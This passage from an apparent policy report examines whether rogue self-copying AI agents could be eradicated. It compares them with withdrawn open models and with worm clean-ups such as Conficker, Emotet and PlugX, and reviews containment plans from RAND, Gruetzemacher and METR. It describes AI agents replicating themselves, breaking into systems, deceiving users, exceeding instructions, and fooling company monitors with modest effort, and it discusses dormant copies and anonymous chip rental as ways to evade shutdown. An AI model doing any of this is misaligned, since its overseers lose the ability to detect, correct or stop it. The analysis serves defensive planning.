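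By May 2026, AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice* offered the models on Hugging Face, including the large one, along with the missing code, which its maintainers had taken from a community copy. Microsoft still offered at least two smaller VibeVoice models in July 2026.

None of the withdrawals in 2024 and 2025 was a determined attempt at recall. The licences of WizardLM-2, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and VibeVoice allowed redistribution, so Microsoft and Runway had little basis for demanding deletion. Neither company is known to have asked Hugging Face to remove the new uploads. The cases show that deleting the official page does not remove a popular model from circulation, but not how much a developer, a hub and a government could achieve together.

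### What a hub can remove

Efforts to remove a withdrawn model would most obviously start with Hugging Face, which Özcan and colleagues describe as the central repository for open models, with more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. If Hugging Face removed a model and blocked new uploads with the same checksum, most people would lose the easiest way to get it. But an uploader could get around the block by changing the file slightly, and Chinese developers also publish on ModelScope, Alibaba's model hub.

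In October 2026, Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai. The uploader had removed its safeguards and advertised it for cyberattacks. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that similar models stayed up, including some from the same uploader. In July, the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Skilled criminals could make such versions themselves from the original weights, so takedowns are useful mainly against people who lack the skill to do so.

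Legal pressure can also get a known uploader to remove model weights. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that, after a notice from Meta, an open-source project removed altered Llama models from all the repositories it controlled. The project could not delete copies that others had already downloaded.

When one site bans a model, users may move it to another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced a ban on models designed to depict real people, and gave uploaders a short time before it removed the models. Users organised an archive during that time. They later uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. A hub that wants to limit copying should therefore not announce a removal in advance, though that is unfair to people with legitimate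 uses.

### How archives decay

Some people are trying to make open models independent of any hub. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers torrents of models from Hugging Face and promises that nobody can take them down. In September 2026, the popular models it listed had between one and nine seeders (people sharing a complete copy), although its home page illustrates the idea with a model that 1,240 people are sharing. A 765-gigabyte DeepSeek model had one seeder, and if that person stopped sharing, nobody new could get the whole model from the torrent. The site's downloads also still draw on Hugging Face, and it accepts only models that are already there.

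Interest in a model also fades. Hugging Face showed 2.36 million monthly downloads for the replacement copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in November 2025, 37 percent fewer than in April. Monthly downloads of a companion model that fills in missing parts of pictures fell 86 percent over the same period, from 3.31 million to 476,000.

Even so, a popular model could take decades to disappear. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* recorded 410,100 downloads of GLM-5.3 in the month of its release. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one download in a thousand left a lasting copy, and that owners deleted half of the remaining copies every three years. There would be 410 copies at first, about 13 after 15 years, and an average of 0.4 after 30 years. But the decline could start over at any time if one person shared a copy again.

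Less popular models probably disappear much sooner. The known cases are a biased sample, because journalists report on withdrawn models that someone uploads again and would miss any obscure model that nobody had kept.

Storing a large model is also much easier than using it. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and takes up about 1.4 terabytes, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. It fits on an ordinary external drive. An H100 graphics processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take at least 18 of them just to hold the weights. Most people with private archives of the largest models therefore could not run them without renting a server. This limits how many copies could restart now, but cheaper chips would raise that number.

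### What the EU AI Act can recall

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means getting a system back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it.

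A company could do all of this for a model on its own servers by switching off access. For open weights, withdrawal could mean deleting the official files and asking hubs to remove copies. Recall would be harder, because the developer can't remotely disable a downloaded file, and a user who sent the file back could keep a copy. The developer could ask known users to delete it, and large companies might agree to avoid trouble with regulators. But the Commission's request would go to the provider, not to people who have the weights on private disks.

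According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models encourages developers of open models to focus on safeguards before release, because they can hardly monitor use afterwards.

A law that reached private disks would have to ban possession. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* does not advocate this, and argues that a ban would need worldwide enforcement, severe penalties and extreme surveillance. It notes that laws against pirated films and child abuse images have eliminated neither. This comparison holds for small models but is a little too pessimistic for the largest ones. A pirated film can be watched on a phone, whereas a model like Kimi K3 needs a server with many specialised chips, so authorities could inspect data centres instead of searching homes.

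### Is an archive a reservoir?

By analogy, archived weights meet only part of the definition of a reservoir. They can last for a long time, but they cannot spread anything unaided, which makes them more like smallpox virus in a freezer than Chad's infected dogs.

Unlike laboratories that hold smallpox virus, a public hub gives model weights to anyone who asks. Some of Palisade's agents downloaded the weights for their new copies from Hugging Face. The hub supplied most of the material for the copying but did not start it. If enough agents or people kept turning archived models into rogue copies, they and the archives would together maintain the rogue population and fit the definition of a reservoir. No such population is known, so "stock" is the better term for the archives at present.

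People who say that archives would defeat any clean-up may mean that a particular rogue AI could come back, or that someone could make a new one. Whether a particular agent could come back depends on which weights it used:

| The rogue agent ran on | What public archives contain | What someone could restore from them |
|---|---|---|
| An unaltered open model | The same weights | The model, but not the agent's instructions or notes |
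| An open model that someone trained further | The original weights | The original model; the extra training would have to be repeated |
| A model that its developer never published | Nothing, unless the weights leaked | Nothing |

Public archives alone would therefore rarely be enough to restore the same agent, which would take a dormant copy with its harness and instructions. How much the missing parts matter depends on why the agent went rogue. If its instructions were the cause, the archived weights are no more dangerous than those of similar models. If the cause was a tendency the model acquired in training, any copy might behave the same way in a similar situation, which would be a good reason to remove that model from hubs.

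The claim that archives make some new rogue AI possible is much harder to dispute. It would be true even if no AI had ever gone rogue, because a rogue AI requires only a capable model and someone who would misuse it or carelessly lose control of it. Deleting one model would do little to reduce this risk while similar ones remained available. *The open-source runway* (Jordamøn, 2026) reports that by January 2026 outside developers had made 113,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models alone. A campaign could therefore eradicate one rogue AI and still have to guard against others, much as the end of smallpox did not remove the threat of mpox.

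### New releases

New models also add to the archives. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that open models were about a year behind the best closed ones, with a range of 5 to 22 months depending on the task. In February 2026 the essay *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* put the recent lag at 6 to 12 months. Claude Opus 4.6, which installed working copies in 81 percent of Palisade's runs, came out that month. At that lag, an open model would match it between August 2026 and February 2027, and nobody could then withdraw that ability by switching off a server.

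The supply of new open models could slow. Jordamøn reports that Alibaba has kept its strongest models closed since September 2025 and publishes only smaller ones. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in some data centres abroad. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Z.ai's next large model, GLM-5.5, is behind schedule and may slip into 2027 or later. The gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if the company lost all its computing power abroad. Such delays would give defenders more time to prepare for each new level of ability, but they would not remove any model that is already public.

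### Do old weights become less dangerous?

Old weights could become less dangerous if software companies keep fixing flaws and defenders use better AI than attackers can download, whereas frozen smallpox virus becomes more dangerous as immunity declines. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the forecast *AI 2027*, takes this view of old weights in an exchange that the February 2026 essay quotes. He expects that if an open model reached a dangerous level around 2028, much stronger closed systems could by then find and stop people who misused it, though he says he is not confident.

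The essay replies that this defence would require close surveillance of AI users worldwide, which no single country could impose and governments could not arrange in time. The reply is persuasive for the next few years but weaker as a claim about old weights in general. Defenders can also make an old model less useful by repairing the machines it would attack, which doesn't require watching every user.

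Evidence from 2026 suggests that fixing software flaws would help, but not on every device. Stokel-Walker reports that in a test by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. If attempts were independent, ten of them would give a 72 percent chance of at least one success. Once a browser company has fixed a flaw, though, such an attack works only on people who have not installed the update. Household devices often go years without updates, so an old model could remain a threat to them for much longer. A better harness or further training can also make an old model more capable, and the worm that Guan and colleagues built read security warnings published after its model's training had ended.

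Defences against some harms do not improve with time. Stable Diffusion 1.5, for example, is several generations out of date but can still produce the abusive images that led researchers to press for its removal.

Open weights also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work. According to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*, it then used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to analyse and contain the attack. If governments deleted every capable open model from public hubs, law-abiding defenders would lose this option, while attackers could keep their private copies.

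## Computer worms: Conficker, Emotet and PlugX

A computer worm spreads from machine to machine without help, as a rogue AI copy might. The campaigns against Conficker, Emotet and PlugX are therefore among the closest precedents for trying to eradicate self-copying software. In all three, defenders took over some or all of the channels through which the malware's operators sent commands, but none removed the malware from every machine.

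### Conficker and the race for its domains

Microsoft patched a serious flaw in Windows on 23 October 2008. Conficker, a worm that used this flaw, appeared four weeks later. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the US government, cites an estimate that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. A second version of the worm also spread on USB drives, so even after a company had cleaned its whole network, an employee could reinfect it by plugging in an infected drive.

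Conficker turned infected machines into a botnet, a network that an operator can command remotely. Each day the worm generated a list of 250 internet domains and tried to contact them for new instructions. Its unknown author could send instructions by registering any one of these domains, so defenders had to block all 250.

Researchers worked out how the worm generated the list, so they could predict it. In early 2009 Microsoft, academics, security companies and the companies that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group and began registering the domains before the worm's operators could. The group directed the domains to sinkholes, servers that record which machines make contact but send no instructions. An earlier attempt against the Srizbi spam botnet had lasted about two weeks before the security company behind it ran short of money and Srizbi's operators regained control.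 This time ICANN, which coordinates domain names worldwide, waived its fees.

The worm's author responded with a version that generated 50,000 domains a day, most of them under national endings such as China's .cn. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries in more than 100 countries to cooperate. Nearly all agreed, and China did so quickly, but a few said their national laws did not allow it.

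The longer list made even a low error rate much more harmful. If defenders missed one domain in 10,000, a list of 250 a day would leave about nine gaps a year, and a list of 50,000 would leave five every day. The actual record was better. The Rendon Group knows of two missed domains, both in March 2009, which let some machines upgrade to the new version.

But the new version could also pass updates directly between infected machines, without using a domain. In April 2009 the worm's author used this route to install a program that sold fake antivirus software. The group had therefore cut off the machines running older versions, which were most of the botnet, but not those running the newest. No later update is known.

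### Why the infection outlasted its operators

Blocking the domains did not remove the worm from infected computers, where it kept running and trying to spread. In May 2009 the security company Symantec estimated that Conficker was still infecting 50,000 machines a day, some of them for a second time. The group also could not use its sinkholes to delete the worm, because the worm's author had used encryption to stop anyone else from commanding it.

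Blocking counts as control on the Dahlem scale, since the author might regain the botnet if the group stopped. The group's members considered cutting off the author their biggest success and not getting infected machines cleaned their biggest failure. A year after the outbreak began, between 5 and 13 million machines still had one of the older versions.

*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used the sinkhole records to track Conficker infections in 62 countries. Infections peaked around the end of 2010, two years after the patch, and then fell by a median of 37 percent a year. Nearly a million machines worldwide were still infected after six years. If infections kept falling by 37 percent a year, it would take about another 30 years to reduce a million to one.

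Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres that told internet providers which customers had infected machines and helped those customers clean them. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections fell faster there, but their comparison included too few of these countries to rule out a small effect. Providers may also have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous, in which case the success of the blocking made removal less likely. But the machines were still vulnerable to other attacks. About 15 percent of the internet addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a more recent threat, also appeared in the records of Conficker infections.

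In many countries, Conficker declined more slowly than the old versions of Windows it ran on, so the computers still infected were probably ones whose owners rarely replaced or updated them. Two North American internet providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were soon reinfected. Repeating the same campaign would mostly have missed the same computers, as with polio in closed districts.

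### Emotet's removal and return

Emotet spread mainly through spam email, so it was not a worm in the strict sense. Its operators used infected computers to install other malware, including ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. In January 2021 police in several countries took over its servers. An FBI agent's affidavit (Newman 2021, *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means*) reports that about 1.6 million computers worldwide appeared to have been infected at some point since April 2020.

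The police went further than the Conficker group by changing the malware. They put their own file on a server from which infected computers downloaded updates. It replaced Emotet's encryption keys and its list of servers, so the operators could no longer reach any computer that installed the file. The file also had a timer that uninstalled Emotet on 25 April.

A computer could receive the file only if it was switched on and contacted a server that the police controlled. By 19 February, about 2,000 of the more than 45,000 computers in the United States that appeared to be infected had received it. Some of the others had probably been cleaned or replaced already, but Newman writes that thousands of computers known to be infected had not received the file. The file also left in place any other malware that Emotet had installed.

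Emotet returned in mid-November 2021, ten months after the takedown, when computers infected with TrickBot, another criminal botnet, began downloading a new version of Emotet. Its source code had survived, along with people who could use it and an allied botnet that could spread it, so the return did not come from the old infections. Cleaning every computer infected with Emotet would not have prevented this, just as removing every running copy of a rogue AI would not stop someone from starting another with stored weights.

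### PlugX and the unplugged drives

PlugX is a family of spying programs. According to the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, a hacking group that worked for the Chinese government used a version that spread on USB drives. In *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road*, Szappanos describes outbreaks in countries as far apart as Papua New Guinea, Ghana and Mongolia.

This version of PlugX contacted a single internet address for its commands, and by 2023 its operators no longer held that address. In September of that year, Félix Aimé and Charles Meslay of the French security company Sekoia bought the address for $7. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that infected machines contacted it from more than 2.5 million addresses in over 170 countries within six months.

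The number of infected machines was probably much smaller. Home internet connections change address, typically every 24 hours in Germany, so one machine can appear under many addresses. Aimé and Meslay saw 90,000 to 100,000 addresses on any one day. That count can miss machines, because an office with 50 infected computers may use one address, and a computer switched off that day would not appear.

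Unlike Conficker, PlugX accepted commands from whoever held the address. This made the abandoned botnet dangerous, because a criminal could have bought the address as easily as the researchers did, but it also made cleaning possible. Aimé and Meslay found two methods:

- **The built-in delete command.** PlugX already had a command that removed it from a computer. This left any infected USB drive untouched.
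- **A cleaning program.** This removed PlugX from the computer and from any infected drive plugged in at the time. It was more intrusive, because it deleted and moved files on the drive.

Neither method could clean an unplugged drive. PlugX runs only on a computer, so the copy on the drive cannot contact the server or receive a command. Like a latent infection, it stays inactive until someone opens the drive on a computer, and it can then reinfect one that had been cleaned. Neither method could reach computers that never connect to the internet, and this version of PlugX could spread to them on drives.

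### Permission to clean other people's machines

Aimé and Meslay left the decision to clean machines to each country's police and computer emergency team. In many countries it is a crime to change someone else's computer without permission, even to remove malware, and no court can authorise it worldwide. A mistake could also damage the files of people who did not know anyone was working on their computers. Sekoia therefore built a website where each participating country could choose which networks to clean.

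Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for records of infected machines and 22 showed interest in cleaning them, but only ten went ahead with the cleaning, under the supervision of the Paris prosecutor. The operation sent 59,475 cleaning commands to 5,539 addresses, or nearly 11 per address. Some addresses probably had several infected computers behind them. The operation mostly used the delete command, so some computers may also have been reinfected from drives.

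The FBI worked with French police, who had control of the PlugX server by July 2024, according to Courthouse News. American judges can normally authorise searches only in their own district. An exception allows one warrant to cover hacked computers in five or more districts, and the FBI had used it in April 2021 to seek permission to remove hackers' tools from private email servers (Justice Department (2021)). For PlugX, the FBI first tested the delete command to make sure it did not affect other files. It then obtained nine successive warrants, the ninth limited to 14 days.

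The FBI asked to delay telling owners because publicity might prompt the hackers to change the malware. It planned to notify the owners afterwards through their internet providers. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the Justice Department. In its December affidavit, the FBI had said numerous infected computers remained.

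The American and French-led clean-up totals add up to fewer than 10,000 even if they do not overlap, about a tenth of the addresses Aimé and Meslay had seen in a day. Legal authority and national participation therefore limited the clean-up more than technology did.

By analogy with these cases, the American exception would probably cover a rogue AI copy that had broken into someone's server. It might not cover a dormant copy that someone had deliberately saved to their own disk, because nobody had hacked that computer. Police would need a different legal basis for searching it.

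### How the three campaigns ended

| | Conficker | Emotet | PlugX (USB version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Control cut** | Mostly, from February 2009; the newest version received another update that April | Yes, in January 2021 | Yes; researchers acquired the abandoned address in September 2023 |
| **Machines cleaned** | By owners, companies and automatic tools, at a median net decline of 37% a year | Those that received the police file | About 4,258 American computers and networks; commands sent to 5,539 addresses in the French-led operation |
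| **What persisted** | Nearly a million infected machines after six years | Source code, people able to use it, and an allied botnet | Machines in countries that did not take part, and unplugged drives |
| **Returned** | It never left, but its author is not known to have regained control | Yes, in November 2021 | It never left, but its operators are not known to have regained control |

### Where AI copies would be harder to remove

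No one has yet run such a campaign against rogue AI copies, so the following comparison is inferred from the three cases and the replication tests of 2026.

The main difficulty is that an AI copy might not need an operator. Sinkholes worked because Conficker and PlugX depended on outside instructions, and defenders could take over the addresses the malware contacted to get them. A rogue AI copy could plan its next step on the machine where it was running, so cutting its connection to other copies would not stop it. The weaker devices infected by Guan and colleagues' worm would be an exception.

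AI copies could also adapt faster. Conficker's author released five versions in less than five months, and defenders had time to study each one and respond. Domain blocking worked because every machine with the same version followed the same predictable rule. AI agents could vary their methods from one machine to the next, as some did in Palisade's tests. PlugX's delete command is an even less promising model, since a rogue agent would have no such command unless someone had built one in, and the agent might be able to remove it.

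### Where they would be easier to remove

AI copies would be much easier to notice than worms. The Rendon Group reports that Conficker avoided detection partly by using little computing power or network capacity. A capable AI model cannot do that, because its files are very large and the chips it runs on use a lot of power. Palisade's largest Qwen model needs two H100s, which can draw up to 700 watts each, or together about as much as a small heater. That would stand out in a home or small office, but not in a data centre full of similar machines.

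Rogue AI copies would also have fewer possible hosts. Conficker could run on almost any unpatched Windows computer, including millions whose owners never checked them. Servers with data-centre GPUs are expensive, and most have professional operators who would lose money if someone else used the chips. If those operators checked what their GPUs were running, infections there would probably disappear much faster than Conficker's, which fell by 37 percent a year.

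Stored AI copies would be less likely than PlugX to restart by accident. Someone can unknowingly start PlugX by opening an infected USB drive, but opening a drive that holds model weights does not start the model. These advantages would shrink if small models learned to spread among household devices, whose owners could be as hard to reach as the people whose computers still had Conficker after six years.

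## Plans for removing rogue AI copies, and the dispute over whether they could work

Plans for dealing with a rogue AI copy focus on the machines, networks and power it depends on, because cutting off an operator's commands, as defenders did with worms, might not stop it. No one has yet had to use any of these plans.

### Containment, then neutralisation

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response to a rogue AI into two stages. Containment stops the AI from operating freely by restricting the data centres, networks, power, factories and robots it needs. Neutralisation then removes the threat before anyone lifts the restrictions. On the Dahlem scale, containment is closer to control, because the AI may survive it, and neutralisation is closer to eradication.

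The plan treats accidents and hostile AI differently. If many AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, automatic circuit breakers can disconnect them, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices crash. A hostile AI would adapt to whatever people did, so officials would escalate step by step and keep each measure in place until they had verified that it was safe to stop. Gruetzemacher sets out three classes of measures, which for a hostile AI would be:

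| Class | Effect on infrastructure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI tools against the rogue one |
| 1 | Significant restrictions | Shutting down computer clusters or cloud regions, cutting network connections, recalling robots |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Cutting power and industrial production |

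Gruetzemacher recommends that officials move up to the next class of measures only when the AI is doing roughly as much damage as those measures would cause. Class 2 measures would probably harm billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water, so he reserves them for cases where humanity is about to lose control of its future. He also recommends preparing food supplies and backup power in advance, partly because leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they expect people to survive it.

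Class 1 measures work only if the AI depends on infrastructure that the authorities can reach. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that a sophisticated AI might have spread to consumer devices, and that even a swarm of fairly simple agents would be hard to eradicate once widespread. The best time to act would be soon after an escape, while the AI still depended on a few identifiable machines. That period could be short. In Palisade's demonstration, each new copy took about 54 minutes, although the target machines were deliberately weak.

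### Dormant copies after containment ends

Gruetzemacher argues that if officials restored the networks and power without removing the AI, copies that had stopped only because their machines were off could start again. A hostile AI might also have left dormant copies on other people's devices, along with a program to restart them once restrictions eased. The returning AI could have learned from its first failure. Gruetzemacher expects that such a copy would still run, though very slowly if it had to work across many small devices. Containment, like ART for HIV, works only while it continues.

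Gruetzemacher's one nearly certain remedy is to replace the network and computing infrastructure or leave some restrictions in place indefinitely. For example, a country could restore its power but keep its computers disconnected. He thinks governments are unlikely to do this unless the damage already threatens human survival. An AI that stayed quiet would make this remedy even harder to carry out, because people would be tempted to reconnect machines that seemed clean. Stem-cell transplants are a similar last resort for HIV.

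Even replacing the infrastructure might not be enough. Someone could keep a dormant copy on an unplugged drive and later connect it to a new computer, as people did unknowingly with drives that carried PlugX. A complete clean-up would therefore have to include offline storage, which is much harder to search than a data centre.

The plan also lacks a method for its most important step, verifying that the threat is gone. Officials are supposed to keep restrictions in place until then, but Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification for later work. Polio campaigns needed decades of surveillance before three years without a case could count as meaningful evidence that the disease was gone. Without something comparable for AI copies, officials would have to either keep restrictions in place with no clear end or guess when it was safe to lift them.

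### Three emergency options

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, published by RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do worldwide, alone and at short notice, in an extreme emergency. He assumes that a rogue AI threatens a catastrophe and has spread around the globe or soon will. Gruetzemacher reviewed this paper and builds on it, so their two papers are not independent.

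**Electromagnetic pulse.** A nuclear warhead exploded high above the Earth produces a pulse that can create damaging voltages in electronics on the ground. In theory, this could destroy the computers running the AI. But buildings weaken the pulse, and a windowless building with metal walls would reduce its strength tenfold. Each explosion would also produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and a tenth of the world's land about 150.

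The pulse does the most damage to equipment with long cables, and its effect also depends on whether a device is switched on. An unplugged drive holding a dormant copy would therefore probably be among the things most likely to survive. People could lose the power grids and communications they needed to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear attack and retaliate. Vermeer doubts this option is viable.

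**Internet shutdown.** This is meant to stop copies from spreading and coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Stopping the largest network operators from routing traffic.** This could make most of the internet unreachable, but most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes.
- **Shutting down the domain name system.** This system translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its top-level servers, nine of them based in the United States, so Vermeer considers this more feasible. However, stored copies of the directory would keep most names working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
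- **Disconnecting cables and exchange points.** There are more than 1,000 places where networks exchange traffic and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, besides satellites and private links. Vermeer thinks it would be impossible to disconnect them all in time.

Any of these would also disrupt banking, public safety and the control of industrial plants. None would remove any copies, and people would have to organise the clean-up without the internet. A partial shutdown could still slow the spread, because copying a model takes a fast connection. At a hundredth of the usual speed, a 19-minute transfer of weights would take about 31 hours, which would give defenders longer to find each copy before it could make another.

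**Specialised AI tools.** Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed, and a hunter-killer AI, which would find copies and delete them. Both would do less direct damage than the other options, but people could lose control of either. A hunter-killer AI might need as much freedom as its target to defeat it, and the safeguards that kept it under control could make it too weak.

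Defenders could give their own AI whole data centres, whereas a rogue AI would have to take computing power from many poorly secured machines. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the safeguards. Gruetzemacher would use such tools mainly after containment, because they act too slowly to stop an emergency but could help remove any remaining copies.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three options for emergency action by one country is likely to be reliable, although AI tools look more promising than the other two. He left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which he writes would probably be better where officials know which machines to target. He also expects countries to have better options if they plan together before a crisis. His paper is therefore a strong argument against relying on a last-minute global shutdown, but it does not show that a slower,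 coordinated clean-up would fail.

### RAND's exercise on rogue agents

Planning ahead matters partly because officials might not know at first that they were dealing with a rogue AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which a total of 50 current and former officials, analysts and other researchers played senior members of the US government. In the scenario, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones and other machines, killing 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible.

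The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed:

| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and deter further action, for example around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, if possible including China |
| A rogue AI | Work quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading |

Participants considered these responses incompatible, since the United States could hardly prepare to fight China while asking for its help. They did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

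In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide. All four groups then wanted international cooperation, including a confidential channel to China that the two countries had set up beforehand. They also wanted to shut down infected machines selectively, but did not know which machines were most at risk or how to reach the companies that ran them. Participants in two groups disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

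Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible at that stage. The exercise provides little evidence for this because its scenario assumed the agents were already everywhere. It provides better evidence about the first week, when uncertainty about the attacker could delay the measures most likely to work. If copies doubled every few days, a week's delay could leave several times as many to remove.

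### Could a rogue population survive?

METR's 2024 analysis of rogue replication found no decisive barrier to rogue agents reaching a large scale. One argument for this view is that many chips are already in private hands, and an agent with money could pay people to buy or rent them for it. Some companies have rented out servers with eight H100s without checking the customer's identity. If the agents worked in many separate groups, finding one group would not necessarily lead investigators to the rest. Police have had similar difficulty eliminating criminal hacker networks and insurgencies. A country with weak rules could also shelter agents that other countries had shut out.

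Because of the same concern, Segerie (2024) argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that AI safety researchers should make a non-proliferation treaty one of their main proposals. He argued that it would be too late once AI systems could copy themselves and adapt without people, and that openly released models made this a severe threat.

Sceptics in the debate that followed thought rogue agents would remain marginal. The agents would constantly have to avoid shutdown while competing with AI companies that had far more chips, and they would become easier to detect as they grew. Crime might bring in money, but sellers could refuse to provide computing power to customers who could not prove who they were.

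The hardware requirements support the sceptics on scale. Running 1,000 separate copies of Kimi K3, at 18 H100s each, would take 18,000 of these chips. They could draw up to 12.6 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a power company. A single copy would draw up to 12.6 kilowatts, roughly as much as a few electric ovens, and could fit in an ordinary office building. These figures overstate the difficulty somewhat, because one loaded model can serve many agents at once and smaller models need far fewer chips.

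### METR's findings inside AI companies

There is better evidence about rogue agents inside the companies that build them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the group's first Frontier Risk Report, for which METR researchers had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. They concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. But they also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

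METR found that agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if the results were easy to check. They were significantly worse at stealth, strategic judgement and predicting what an opponent would do, all of which they would need to survive an investigation. The agents often deceived users or exceeded their instructions to finish a difficult task, but outside artificial tests, METR knew of none that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power.

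The companies' ordinary monitoring was less reassuring. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic played a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's planning notes. Current models do most of their difficult reasoning in text that monitors can read, so METR thinks they would find it very hard to do the same.

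The OpenAI incident of July 2026 fits this distinction between routine monitoring and a determined search. OpenAI took eight days to notice suspicious activity, but no agents are known to have kept running after it intervened.

Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* quotes the researchers as limiting METR's conclusion to agents as of February and March 2026, and METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. The conclusion also applies only inside the companies, which own the machines and can inspect or switch off all of them. Investigators would not have that power over an agent that had moved its weights to computers in several countries.

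### Zero copies or a small population

Much of the disagreement is about the goal. Those who think removal is impractical usually mean that nobody could find the last copy, while those who doubt the threat mean that the population would never grow large enough to matter, and both could be right. In the forum debate, even some people who expected rogue agents to survive a concerted shutdown accepted that the world could deny them most of its chips.

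In the same debate, Gedeon asked whether a rogue population would level off or keep becoming more capable. If it levelled off, people might be able to live with it as they live with ordinary computer crime. If it kept improving, keeping it small would become harder each year, and the case for removing every copy early would be much stronger. Gedeon was unsure which would happen but feared that shutting the agents down would be extremely difficult once they were loose.

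A simple calculation shows what control could achieve without removing dormant copies. The illustrative figures used earlier, 1,000 dormant copies with a 0.1 percent chance each of restarting in a year, give an average of one restart a year. If the reproduction number of running copies, R, is below 1, a restart leads to an average of 1 + R + R² + …, or 1/(1 − R), running copies in total:

| R | Average number of running copies per restart |
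|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No limit, until suitable machines run out |

At an R of 0.5, a thousand dormant copies would cause about two running copies a year, which defenders could probably handle. Restarts would then resemble imported measles cases in a well-vaccinated country. But defenders would have to keep R low permanently. If a new software flaw or a cheaper chip raised R above 1, the same dormant copies could start a lasting epidemic.

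Control is also a reasonable goal only if a few copies can't do much harm. Two agents that send spam are a nuisance, but two that can disable a power grid or help someone make a biological weapon could cause a catastrophe before anyone found them. The acceptable number of running copies therefore depends on what the model can do, and might be zero for a sufficiently dangerous one. Even then, society could reduce the harm by protecting the power grid and controlling the equipment needed to make weapons, as Gruetzemacher recommends.

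### What permanent control would need

No single organisation could keep R low everywhere. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note that no central authority governs AI agents on the open internet, so controlling them increasingly depends on shared rules, public infrastructure and collective action. The study is mainly about agents that organisations deploy deliberately. A rogue copy would be harder to govern because no organisation would be responsible for it.

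Four measures would address the main weaknesses in the plans described above. Parts of some of them exist in late 2026:

| Measure | What it would do | What exists in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking advanced chips | Show where large models could run, so that inspectors knew where to look | US export rules restrict who can buy or use some chips, which is not the same as knowing where each chip is |
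| Checks on cloud customers | Make it harder for an agent to rent computing power under a false identity | No worldwide requirement; practice varies between providers |
| Shared incident reporting | Warn other defenders early and help establish who or what is responsible | The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents; some companies also report incidents privately to METR |
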